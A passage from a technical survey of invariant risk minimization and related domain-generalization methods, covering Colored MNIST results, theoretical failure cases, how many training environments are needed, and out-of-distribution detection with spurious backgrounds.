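For color, both derivatives can be zero only if c = 0, since otherwise c would have to equal 0.8 and 0.6 at once. The color predictor still has the lower loss, so the digit predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 24.5. The closer the environments are to each other, the larger λ must be. If the color matched the label in 86% and 84% of cases instead of 90% and 80%, the threshold would be 25 times higher.

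### Results on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments, ten times for each method:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant classifier | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% achievable from color alone, presumably because the network also memorized some examples. At test, IRMv1 is about 50 points more accurate than ERM and 6 points less accurate than a network that never sees the color. IRMv1's predictions are not perfectly invariant, especially for extreme scores, where there are few examples for estimating the label probabilities.

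The comparison has a serious problem, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using accuracy on the test environment as well as the training environments, and did not tune ERM in the same way. Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks per method with random settings and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 network with the best training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero. Good settings therefore exist, but selecting by the training objective did not find them.

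### A non-invariant predictor that passes the test

Kamath and colleagues object mainly to the step from the full constraint to IRMv1. In the full constraint, w is compared with every possible function of the features, but in IRMv1 it is compared only with other multiples of the score. Any predictor that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies this linear version, but the linear version may admit others. Arjovsky and colleagues had noticed this and left open whether minimizing the loss would eliminate the extra predictors.

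It does not always do so. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two numbers, the digit class x_inv and the color x_env, each 1 or −1. The digit class disagrees with the label with probability 0.1. The color disagrees with probability 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 at test, so the invariant feature is now the better predictor in training. For a score of w₁x_inv + w₂x_env, the solutions and their losses are:

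| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the linear constraint | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version puts more weight on color than ERM does. As λ increases, IRMv1 moves from the first solution to the third, so a stronger penalty makes the result worse.

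Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out why. Let a be the average product of digit class and label, here 0.8. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab_e·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b_e·w₂

Only the terms with b_e change between environments, so the equation can hold in both only if 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which ignores the color. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a). In that case the terms with b_e cancel, and what remains is

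w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²)

This has a nonzero solution only if a² is greater than 1/2, meaning the digit class disagrees with the label in less than 14.6% of cases (or, symmetrically, more than 85.4%). The solution does not depend on b_e, so adding training environments of the same kind cannot rule it out. The linear version returns this solution when the color disagrees with the label in less than about 28% of cases, averaged over the training environments. The original Colored MNIST avoids the problem because it has 25% label noise. With the logistic loss, the same kind of failure occurs when the noise is below 7.7%.

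This counterexample is less damaging for worst-group accuracy than for the loss. All three predictors in the table give the digit class more weight than the color, so they all predict the label the digit indicates and are right 90% of the time in every group. The same is true of the extra solution at any noise level above zero, since w₁² > w₂² whenever a < 1. The color affects only the confidence of the predictions. It could still cause errors if the digit were hard to read, which would weaken the invariant feature.

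Neural networks showed part of the predicted failure. When Kamath and colleagues trained the original architecture on images with these noise levels, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and color separately, a design closer to the two-number model.

### Finite samples and the choice between invariant predictors

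The derivations above use exact probabilities, which training data only approximate. Kamath and colleagues considered three environments with digit noise of 0.25 in each and color noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where both versions of IRM find the invariant predictor. They then changed the digit noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and the color noise by similar amounts. After this change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the linear constraint exactly.

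Deviations of this size are common, since the standard error of a noise rate of 0.25 is 0.005 with 7,500 examples in an environment. IRMv1 can handle them with a moderate λ because it penalizes violations of the constraint without forbidding them. Above some value of λ, its solution changes abruptly to the zero predictor. So λ must be large enough to keep the predictor from using color but small enough to allow for sampling error, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

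Even with exact probabilities and the full constraint, IRM can select the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed data with two features, each of which gives an invariant predictor on its own. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of the second varies by environment and can rise to 0.50, no better than always outputting zero. It can vary because the constraint fixes the relation between features and label, but the loss also depends on how often each feature value occurs. If the second predictor has the lower loss in the training environments, IRM selects it.

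### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how many examples the two methods need. They used a version of IRM that minimizes the loss while keeping the penalty below a small limit ε, and found that the result of the comparison depends on how the distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the probability of each label given the full input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor, and for large families of models they need about the same number of examples. The easy-to-learn tasks in the previous section are examples of covariate shift, so IRM has no proven advantage on them.

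By contrast, when the environmental features are effects of the label, as in Colored MNIST, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to a predictor that uses them, and more data does not correct this. For linear and polynomial models, and with enough sufficiently different environments, IRM comes within a distance of √ε of the invariant predictor. The number of examples it needs is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many. This result shows that IRM approaches a better predictor than ERM does, not that it needs fewer examples.

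Ahuja and colleagues tested this on variants of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift variant, they colored digits at random, added no label noise, and selected examples so that color and label usually matched. IRM and ERM had similar test errors. In a variant where the color depended on whether a label had been flipped, IRM had a test error of 45% and ERM had 70%. IRM did much better than ERM, but only slightly better than random guessing, which would have an error of 50%.

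### IRM as a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* avoids the restriction to multiples of a score. Ahuja and colleagues give each training environment its own classifier and predict with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, changing each one to reduce the average's loss on that environment's data. The classifiers are at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one of them alone cannot reduce the loss on its environment.

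At such an equilibrium, the average satisfies the IRM constraint. Suppose there are two environments with classifiers w₁ and w₂, and some classifier w′ would be better than the average in the first. Replacing w₁ with 2w′ − w₂ would make the average equal to w′, which would improve it in the first environment. No such improvement is possible at equilibrium, so the average must be optimal in both environments. The proof works for any family of classifiers closed under addition and multiplication by a number, including many nonlinear ones.

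No known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, however. In the experiments, the accuracy of the average oscillated as one environment increased its reliance on color and the other reduced it. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in a low-accuracy phase, when the average was less correlated with color. The stopping rule depends on human judgment, because they chose its threshold by looking at the accuracy curve. The better of their two variants had a test accuracy of 59.9% on Colored MNIST, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs. IRMv1 scored 62.8% but was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On a similar data set of clothing pictures, the better variant scored 70.2% and IRMv1 55.3%.

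### An alternative constraint

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of the linear version to the way it compares environments. With the squared loss, IRMv1 requires the average of s·y to equal the average of s² in each environment separately. The average of s² can itself change between environments, so nothing forces the average of s·y to stay the same. Huh and Baidya compare the environments directly and require

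E₁[s·y] = E₂[s·y]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two training environments. In the two-number example, this becomes a·w₁ + b₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b₂w₂. Since b₁ and b₂ differ, w₂ must be zero, so the unwanted solution disappears.

The new constraint assumes that label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. Colored MNIST meets these conditions by construction, but data from two hospitals would not if one treated sicker patients than the other. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that methods of this kind could solve Colored MNIST but would fail if the distribution of digits changed.

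Huh and Baidya also changed the optimizer. The usual penalty method needs a very large λ, which makes training unstable. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a second term that accumulates past violations of the constraint, so a moderate penalty is enough. The table gives test results on the original Colored MNIST:

| Method | Optimizer | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 10% | 1.44 |
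| IRMv1 | Penalty | 23% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 |
| New constraint | Penalty | 63% | 0.66 |
| New constraint | Augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 |

With the better optimizer, IRMv1 matches the new constraint in accuracy, so the optimization caused much of its poor accuracy here. The new constraint still has a lower test loss, and the difference is clearer in a version with less label noise, where its test loss was 0.29 compared with 0.47 for IRMv1, again with almost equal accuracy. On two collections of natural photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither method was significantly better than ERM. Huh and Baidya attribute this to the small overlap between the environments, which differ in picture style or natural background.

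### Results from 2026

The most favorable recent evidence comes from text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRMv1 with ERM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created a spurious correlation in each data set in three ways:

- They inserted words that usually matched the label.
- They let a hidden variable influence both the label and an inserted feature.
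- They selected texts so that a feature already present in them usually matched the label.

For inserted words and selected texts, the feature matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none of the test examples. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so they differed only in the training objective.

IRMv1 had the higher test accuracy in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points because it did not use features that were still useful there. The consistency across the three mechanisms is good evidence that IRM can work outside colored digits. But testing on a complete reversal of the correlation most favors a method that removes it. The inserted-word experiments also had 20% label noise, above the range where Kamath and colleagues found that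 the linear version fails.

IRM's results are weaker when the environments come with the data. In their review of earlier work, Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS. On MultiNLI, it helped little when the environments were text genres and more when researchers constructed environments with different amounts of a known bias. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which introduces a software library for shifts between data sources, attributes IRM's limited advantage on natural text to its dependence on sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is.

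In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason for such mixed results. They measure the diversity of the environments with a number γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the average of any environmental feature. If γ is zero, it may be impossible to tell which features are invariant, even with unlimited data. In a Gaussian model where the environments differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(mγ²), where m is the number of environments. Doubling γ therefore cuts the total data needed to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments leaves the total unchanged.

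Zhou and colleagues also prove that diverse environments and enough data may not be sufficient in practice. They construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases and do not show that images or texts are equally difficult.

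## How many environments are needed to isolate invariant features

Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, color, and IRM learned to ignore most of it with two training environments. Photographs have many environmental features, such as lighting, vegetation and camera angle. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, in their model, IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. Few data sets have that many. Later methods need fewer, but each relies on an additional assumption about the data.

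### The Gaussian model

In environment e, the label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The features follow normal distributions that depend on the label:

z_inv ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I)

The data have d_c invariant and d_e environmental features. The parameters η, μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. As in the first section, the function τ turns the features into the input x without losing information. Training data from each environment are unlimited, so sampling error cannot explain a failure.

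A new environment can have any mean μ_e, so worst-group accuracy in training is not a lower bound on accuracy there.

The optimal invariant predictor follows from Bayes' theorem. The log-odds of y = 1 given z_inv are log(η/(1 − η)) plus the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities. The squared terms in the densities cancel, which leaves

(2/σ_c²) μ_c·z_inv + log(η/(1 − η))

The predictor chooses label 1 when this sum is positive. The Bayes classifier for environment e adds the term (2/σ_e²) μ_e·z_e. If both labels are equally common, the accuracies in that environment are

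optimal invariant predictor: Φ(‖μ_c‖/σ_c)

Bayes classifier: Φ(√(‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + ‖μ_e‖²/σ_e²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The second figure is higher whenever μ_e is not zero, but the extra term is correct only for environments with the same ratio μ_e/σ_e².

### A direction that looks invariant

Suppose there are two environmental features and two training environments. All variances are 1, both labels are equally common, μ_c = 1, and the environmental means are μ_1 = (2, 0) and μ_2 = (0, 1). Neither environmental feature is invariant on its own, since each is informative in one environment and useless in the other. But consider the direction

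p = (0.447, 0.894)

The product p·μ_1 is 2 × 0.447 = 0.894, and p·μ_2 is also 0.894. The combined feature p·z_e therefore has the distribution N(0.894y, 1) in both environments. The best classifier on the pair (z_inv, p·z_e) is the same in both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. It predicts the sign of z_inv + 0.894(p·z_e), with these results:

| Environment | Environmental mean | Optimal invariant predictor | Predictor using p | Bayes classifier for that environment |
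|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (2, 0) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Training 2 | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Test | (−2, −1) | 84.1% | 32.7% | 99.3% |

The predictor using p has the lower loss in both training environments, so IRM selects this shortcut over the optimal invariant predictor. In the test environment, p·z_e has mean −1.789y. The score has mean (1 − 1.6)y = −0.6y and variance 1.8, so accuracy is Φ(−0.447), or 32.7%.

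Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a direction exists whenever there are at most d_e environments and their means are linearly independent. When the variances differ, the direction must satisfy

p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃ in every training environment

for some number μ̃. Each environment contributes one linear equation and p has d_e unknown components, so a solution exists. The feature p·z_e then has mean yσ_e²μ̃ and variance σ_e². The best weight on a normal feature of this kind is twice the mean for y = 1 divided by the variance, which is 2μ̃ in every environment.

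Risk extrapolation, an alternative to IRM that penalizes differences in loss between environments, fails on the same example. The shortcut has the same loss in both training environments, so the penalty is zero regardless of its weight.

### One more environment removes the shortcut

If we add the test environment with mean (−2, −1) to the training data, p must have the same dot product with all three means. For the first two means, this requires p to be a multiple of (1, 2). For the first and third, it requires p·(4, 1) = 0, so p must be a multiple of (1, −4). Only p = 0 satisfies both conditions, which removes the environmental features.

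The general proof works the same way. A linear representation has the form Az_inv + Bz_e, where A and B are matrices. If β is the best set of weights in every environment, then

(σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ)β = 2(Aμ_c + Bμ_e)

When all environments have the same variance, subtracting this equation for environment j from the one for environment i leaves

B(μ_i − μ_j) = 0

With d_e + 1 environments in general position (for two features, three points not on one line), the differences between means span all d_e dimensions, so B must be zero and IRM returns the optimal invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues gave a larger sufficient number of environments in 2019. For a one-dimensional representation in this example, that number is five instead of three.

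When the variances are unequal, Rosenfeld and colleagues state the same threshold, with an extra condition on the variances that they describe as mild. However, no set of exactly d_e + 1 environments in general position can meet this condition, and IRM can fail with that many. For example, an invariant feature z_inv could have mean y and variance 1, while the only environmental feature, z_e, has mean y and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2y and variance 3 in the second. The combination 2.414z_inv + z_e has the same best weight, 1, in both environments, and its accuracies are 90.4% and 93.1%, compared with 84.1% for z_inv alone. IRM therefore selects the combination even though there are more environments than environmental features. With unequal variances, IRM generally needs d_e + 2 environments.

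### How the threshold appears in practice

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the prediction with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features alone, and 99.8% on data like the training data if it also used the environmental ones. They trained with IRM five times and then reversed the environmental means. IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data when there were up to six environments, but came close to the optimal invariant predictor when there were more.

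In a few runs, IRM found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with six environments the shortcut is a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss. Training was also unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

A predictor that uses only p·z_e, without the invariant features, still satisfies the IRM constraint. With equally common labels, its accuracy is Φ(σ_e μ̃), which is higher than that of the optimal invariant predictor when σ_e μ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. The example above does not meet this condition, and the predictor's accuracy there is Φ(0.894), or 81.4%. If μ_2 were (0, 2), μ̃ would rise to 1.414 and accuracy to 92.1%, but then reversing both environmental means would reduce accuracy to 7.9%.

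IRM would not select this predictor, because adding z_inv lowers the loss further. But the predictor shows that satisfying the constraint is weak evidence of which features a model uses. In simulations with random environmental means and σ_e = 1, the purely environmental predictor kept its advantage until the number of environments reached about d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 environments.

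### A non-linear predictor that hides its reliance on the background

These thresholds assume that τ is linear and that the model is linear too. One might hope that enough environments would also remove every shortcut in a non-linear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the penalized version of IRM gives no such guarantee, by constructing a predictor in three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the environmental mean of each training environment, for both labels, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
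2. If an example's environmental features lie inside one of the balls, output only z_inv.
3. If they lie outside every ball, output both z_inv and z_e, and classify with the weights that ERM would choose.

High dimensions make this possible. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, an example's squared distance from its mean is about 100. If each ball has a squared radius of 200, at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside. On the rest, the predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. The IRM penalty depends only on the examples outside the balls and is proportional to the square of their share, so it is almost zero.

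Suppose a new environment's mean is at distance D from the nearest training mean. The squared distance of its examples from that training mean is about 100 + D². At D = 20 this is about 500, so nearly all the examples lie outside the balls and the predictor acts like ERM. If the environmental features also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor's error is above about 97.5% by the theorem.

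Each training environment adds a ball, but the construction works for any fixed number of environments. It stops being harmful only when the balls cover the region where new environments can occur. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or distributionally robust training should also do well in that case.

### From existence to trained networks

In the linear case, with fewer environments than the threshold, the best solution to the IRM problem relies on the environmental features, so better optimization cannot help and could make things worse.

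The non-linear theorem is weaker because it proves only that a bad predictor with an almost perfect training objective exists, not that gradient descent finds it. The predictor changes abruptly at the edge of each ball, and learning those edges would reduce a network's loss very little, since the loss differs only on the few examples in a million that fall outside the balls. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM will often favor this predictor because its loss on those examples is lower. But such a small difference is unlikely to influence training, and a finite data set may contain no examples outside the balls.

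The theorem implies that a low loss and a low penalty on the training environments cannot establish that a network will ignore the background in other environments. If a network does ignore it, the cause must lie partly in the architecture, the optimizer or the particular data, and only tests in different environments can confirm that it does. For example, the IRM objective did not guarantee the method's success on Colored MNIST.

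### Finding the invariant subspace from means and variances

IRM uses only the relation between features and label. The Gaussian model also fixes the distribution of the invariant features within each class, which gives a more direct way to find them. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two algorithms for linear τ.

The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input with label 1 in each environment and looks for directions in which these averages do not vary. In the three-environment example, with τ leaving the features unchanged, the averages are

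(1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, −1)

The averages differ only in the last two coordinates, so the only direction in which they don't vary is (1, 0, 0), the invariant feature. ISR-Mean projects the data onto this direction and trains an ordinary classifier there. With only the first two environments, the averages also don't vary along (0, 0.447, 0.894), which is the shortcut p. ISR-Mean therefore needs d_e + 1 environments too. But it makes no assumption about the variances, so it succeeds in the example with variances 1 and 3, where IRM fails with two environments.

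*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, a longer 2023 paper by Wang and Balasubramaniam, extends the method to k classes. Each environment then supplies k averages instead of one, so about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough. With d_e = 50 environmental features and k = 10 classes, the number of environments needed falls from 51 to 6.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many environmental features there are. It compares the covariance matrices of the inputs with label 1. If τ is the linear map Az_inv + Bz_e, their difference is

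(σ_1² − σ_2²)BBᵀ

The invariant part has cancelled, so we can identify the invariant features from the directions in which this matrix is zero. Every method needs at least two environments, because a single environment provides no way to distinguish invariant features from environmental ones.

ISR-Cov needs fewer environments only because it assumes that all environmental features change their variance together. In the original example every variance is 1, so the difference is zero and ISR-Cov learns nothing. If only some environmental features changed their variance, it would treat the rest as invariant. With limited data, it also works poorly when the two variances are close, because sampling error hides the difference.

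Wang and colleagues confirmed both numbers on synthetic data with five invariant features, five environmental features, and 10,000 examples per environment. ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor when it had at least six environments. ISR-Cov matched it with at least two, provided the variances differed. IRMv1 needed more than six in the tests that most resembled the Gaussian model.

They also applied the algorithms to the internal features of trained networks, replacing only the final layer. Here they counted each attribute value, such as a water background, as an environment. The worst-group accuracies were:

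| Benchmark and training method | Original final layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The theorems do not explain the large gains for ERM networks. With two environments, the guarantee for ISR-Mean covers only one environmental dimension, and a network's representation of a background probably has more. Group DRO makes better use of the same attribute labels, since its original networks outperform every corrected ERM network in the table. But subspace recovery can work with fewer labels. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean reached 73.4% with attribute labels for only 10% of the training examples.

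### A logarithmic number of environments

*Iterative Feature Matching*, by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), allows the environmental features to have more varied covariances. In each environment, the covariance matrix is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and a random one. An adversary could choose the arbitrary matrix, but the random one makes it unlikely that environments match by accident. This variation does not help IRM, which can still rely on environmental features when there are at most d_e environments.

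Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses each group once:

1. Take a new group of environments.
2. Find the projection that keeps as many dimensions as possible while giving the features of each class the same covariances in every environment of the group.
3. Apply the projection and repeat with the next group, until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.
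4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

Invariant features have the same covariances in every environment, so no round removes them. Some combinations of environmental features also match within a small group of environments, but with high probability each round removes at least half of the environmental dimensions. Ten rounds are therefore enough for about 1,000 environmental features. The total number of environments needed grows roughly like log d_e, where d_e is the number of environmental dimensions, apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

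The proof depends on using a new group of environments in each round. Combinations remain after the first round because they fit the first group, which gives them no advantage on environments with independent random covariances.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm with 3 invariant features, 32 environmental features and 3 to 15 environments, fewer than the 33 that IRM would need. It had higher test accuracy than ERM, IRM and CORAL, an existing matching method. They could not apply it directly to images, because its matching stage ignores the labels and would discard information needed to classify the images. Instead, they modified CORAL to match distributions at several layers of a network, and tested it on handwritten digits with an added row of noise correlated with the label. This worked better than matching only at the last layer. The result supports the idea of removing environmental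 features in stages, but does not test the logarithmic bound.

They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but call it "extremely brittle". The number of environments a method needs is a poor basis alone for choosing it, because each reduction in that number relies on a more specific assumption about how environments differ, which a user may be unable to check.

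Computation can also be an obstacle. ISR needs only standard matrix operations because the model is linear and Gaussian, but according to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), existing methods for invariance learning in general rely on some form of exhaustive search.

### Identifying the features when the map is non-linear

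Without information about environments, invariant and environmental features cannot be separated when τ is non-linear. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves this for smooth maps. A model could store z_inv + z_e in place of z_inv and undo the change when it reconstructs x. Both versions fit the observations equally well, but in the second, the first coordinate changes with the background.

Environments can resolve the ambiguity if a model has to reproduce the whole distribution of inputs in each one, which is a stronger requirement than the IRM constraint. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapt an earlier result of this kind in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*. They assume that all features are independent given the label and environment, that their densities are smooth and positive, and that the densities of the environmental features vary in sufficiently different ways across d_e + 1 environments. Under these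 assumptions, a model that fits the data recovers the invariant features as a block, which may be a distorted version of z_inv but has no z_e mixed into it.

For normal features with equal variances, the changes are sufficiently different exactly when the environmental means are in general position, which is the same condition as in the linear case. This is consistent with the non-linear failure theorem because that theorem concerns the IRM objective, and the data can contain enough information to separate the features even if IRM does not use it.

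An earlier method, iCaRL, introduced in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), is designed to recover individual features. It allows the features to depend on one another but requires their distribution to belong to a broad family described by k statistics. It also requires k + 1 suitable combinations of label and environment. Each feature contributes at least two statistics, so ten features require at least 21 combinations, or at least 11 environments if there are two labels.

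Their theorem also requires each of these statistics to vary across the combinations. It does not apply to the Gaussian model, because the variance of the invariant features never changes in that model.

The experimental support is mixed. In a non-linear regression test where the environmental feature was much noisier than in training, iCaRL was less sensitive to the change than its competitors, with a squared error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But it was still inaccurate. The target has a variance of 1 in this test, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

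*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the complete causal graph of the hidden features under a non-linear map. Each recovered feature can still be mixed with some of its direct causes. If one of those causes is environmental, the recovered feature cannot safely be treated as invariant.

The table compares the requirements, leaving out technical conditions:

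| Method | Map τ | Main assumption about environments | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Linear | Means in general position | d_e + 1, or d_e + 2 with unequal variances |
| ISR-Mean | Linear | Means in general position | d_e + 1 |
| ISR-Cov | Linear | Environmental variances change together | 2 |
| Iterative feature matching | Linear | Covariances have a random part | Roughly log d_e |
| Block recovery (Li and colleagues) | Non-linear | Densities change in d_e independent ways | d_e + 1 |
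| iCaRL | Non-linear | All k statistics vary | k + 1 combinations of label and environment |

Li and colleagues also argue against discarding the environmental features after separation. Their method uses them to estimate which training environment an example resembles, then gives more weight to the classifier for that environment. This could improve accuracy considerably. In the first training environment of the two-feature example, the Bayes classifier is right 98.7% of the time and the invariant predictor 84.1%. But the same Bayes classifier would be right only 9.0% of the time at the test mean (−2, −1), so the benefit depends on new environments resembling the training environments.

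### If new environments are not adversarial

The thresholds for IRM come from requiring good performance in every possible environment, including one that reverses all the environmental means. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead allow the classifier to fail in a small share of new environments. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from the same population, and that some classifier in the chosen family has a reasonably low error in every environment. They do not assume a Gaussian model or a division into invariant and environmental features.

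Their method selects the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. The number of environments it needs depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments that classifiers can split into two parts in every possible way. A classifier splits the set if its error is clearly below the tolerated level in every environment of one part and above it in every environment of the other. If the dimension is small, good performance in a moderate number of environments is unlikely to be a coincidence.

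Dwork and colleagues prove that this dimension is at most proportional to d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a family of classifiers, and α is the gap between the tolerated error and the best classifier's error. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one, so in the worst case the number of environments needed again grows about linearly with the number of features. It can be far smaller when environments are similar. The guarantee covers most new environments but not a rare one in which the background correlation reverses.

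## Detecting unfamiliar inputs that share a familiar background

The inputs discussed so far all belong to known classes, but a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds may also receive a picture of a boat, which it will label as one of the two kinds of bird. Out-of-distribution detection flags such inputs so that a person or a safer procedure can handle them. A spurious correlation between water backgrounds and waterbirds can make this harder, because boats also appear on water.

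### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score S(x) from the classifier and accepts the input as known if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. Otherwise, it flags the input. One simple score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Another is the energy score, log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the raw output for class k. Raw outputs of (5, 1) and (2, −2) both give a maximum softmax probability of 98.2%, but their energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02, so the energy score retains information that is lost in the softmax probabilities.

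The usual threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for a random score. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50% for a random score.

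### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Ming and colleagues use their data model x = τ(z_inv, z_e) to distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input, both of which show an object of no known class. The input is spurious if its background is known, as with a boat on water, and non-spurious if its background is also unknown, as with a cat indoors. They treat a known bird in a new place as a problem of generalization instead of detection, because the classifier should still label the bird correctly.

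In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) call unfamiliar inputs with a familiar background "shared-nuisance" inputs and argue that they matter most in practice. A manufacturer, for example, wants to find defective products on its own factory floor, not working products in new settings.

### How much the correlation matters

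Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with ERM on their three versions of Waterbirds, which differ in how many birds have their usual background. The spurious test inputs were land and water scenes from Places, without any birds. The non-spurious inputs came from two other collections of scenes and one of photographed numbers. With the energy score, the FPR95 was:

| Birds with usual background | Spurious inputs | Non-spurious inputs (average) |
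|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The rate for spurious inputs rises by 14.5 points, with almost all of the increase between the first two rows. The standard deviation over the four runs is between 12 and 13 points in each row, so the difference has a standard error of about 9 points. The increase is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

In the first row, at 50%, background and label are independent, yet the detector still accepts 60% of the spurious inputs, about three times the rate for non-spurious ones. Most of the difficulty with familiar backgrounds therefore exists without any spurious correlation. As the correlation strengthens, the acceptance rate rises more for non-spurious inputs than for spurious ones, so a stronger correlation harms detection even when the background is new.

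The correlation has a clearer effect on a version of Colored MNIST with zeros and ones on colored backgrounds. The spurious inputs are other digits on the same colors, and their FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then 30.5% as the correlation increased. On CelebA, the FPR95 for spurious inputs rose only from 70.2% to 71.3% when the share of people with the usual combination of hair color and gender rose from about 70% to 80%.

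To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues looked at the predicted classes. On average, the Waterbirds networks classified 93.9% of unfamiliar water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of unfamiliar land scenes as landbirds. This shows that the background influences the prediction, but not how strongly, because even a small weight on the background can decide the class when a picture contains no bird.

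In the CelebA experiment, the task was to tell grey hair from other hair, and the spurious inputs were bald men. The networks classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired, in line with the correlation between grey hair and men in the training data. However, bald men arguably do belong to a known class, since "not grey" would be a defensible answer.

### Scores from outputs and scores from features

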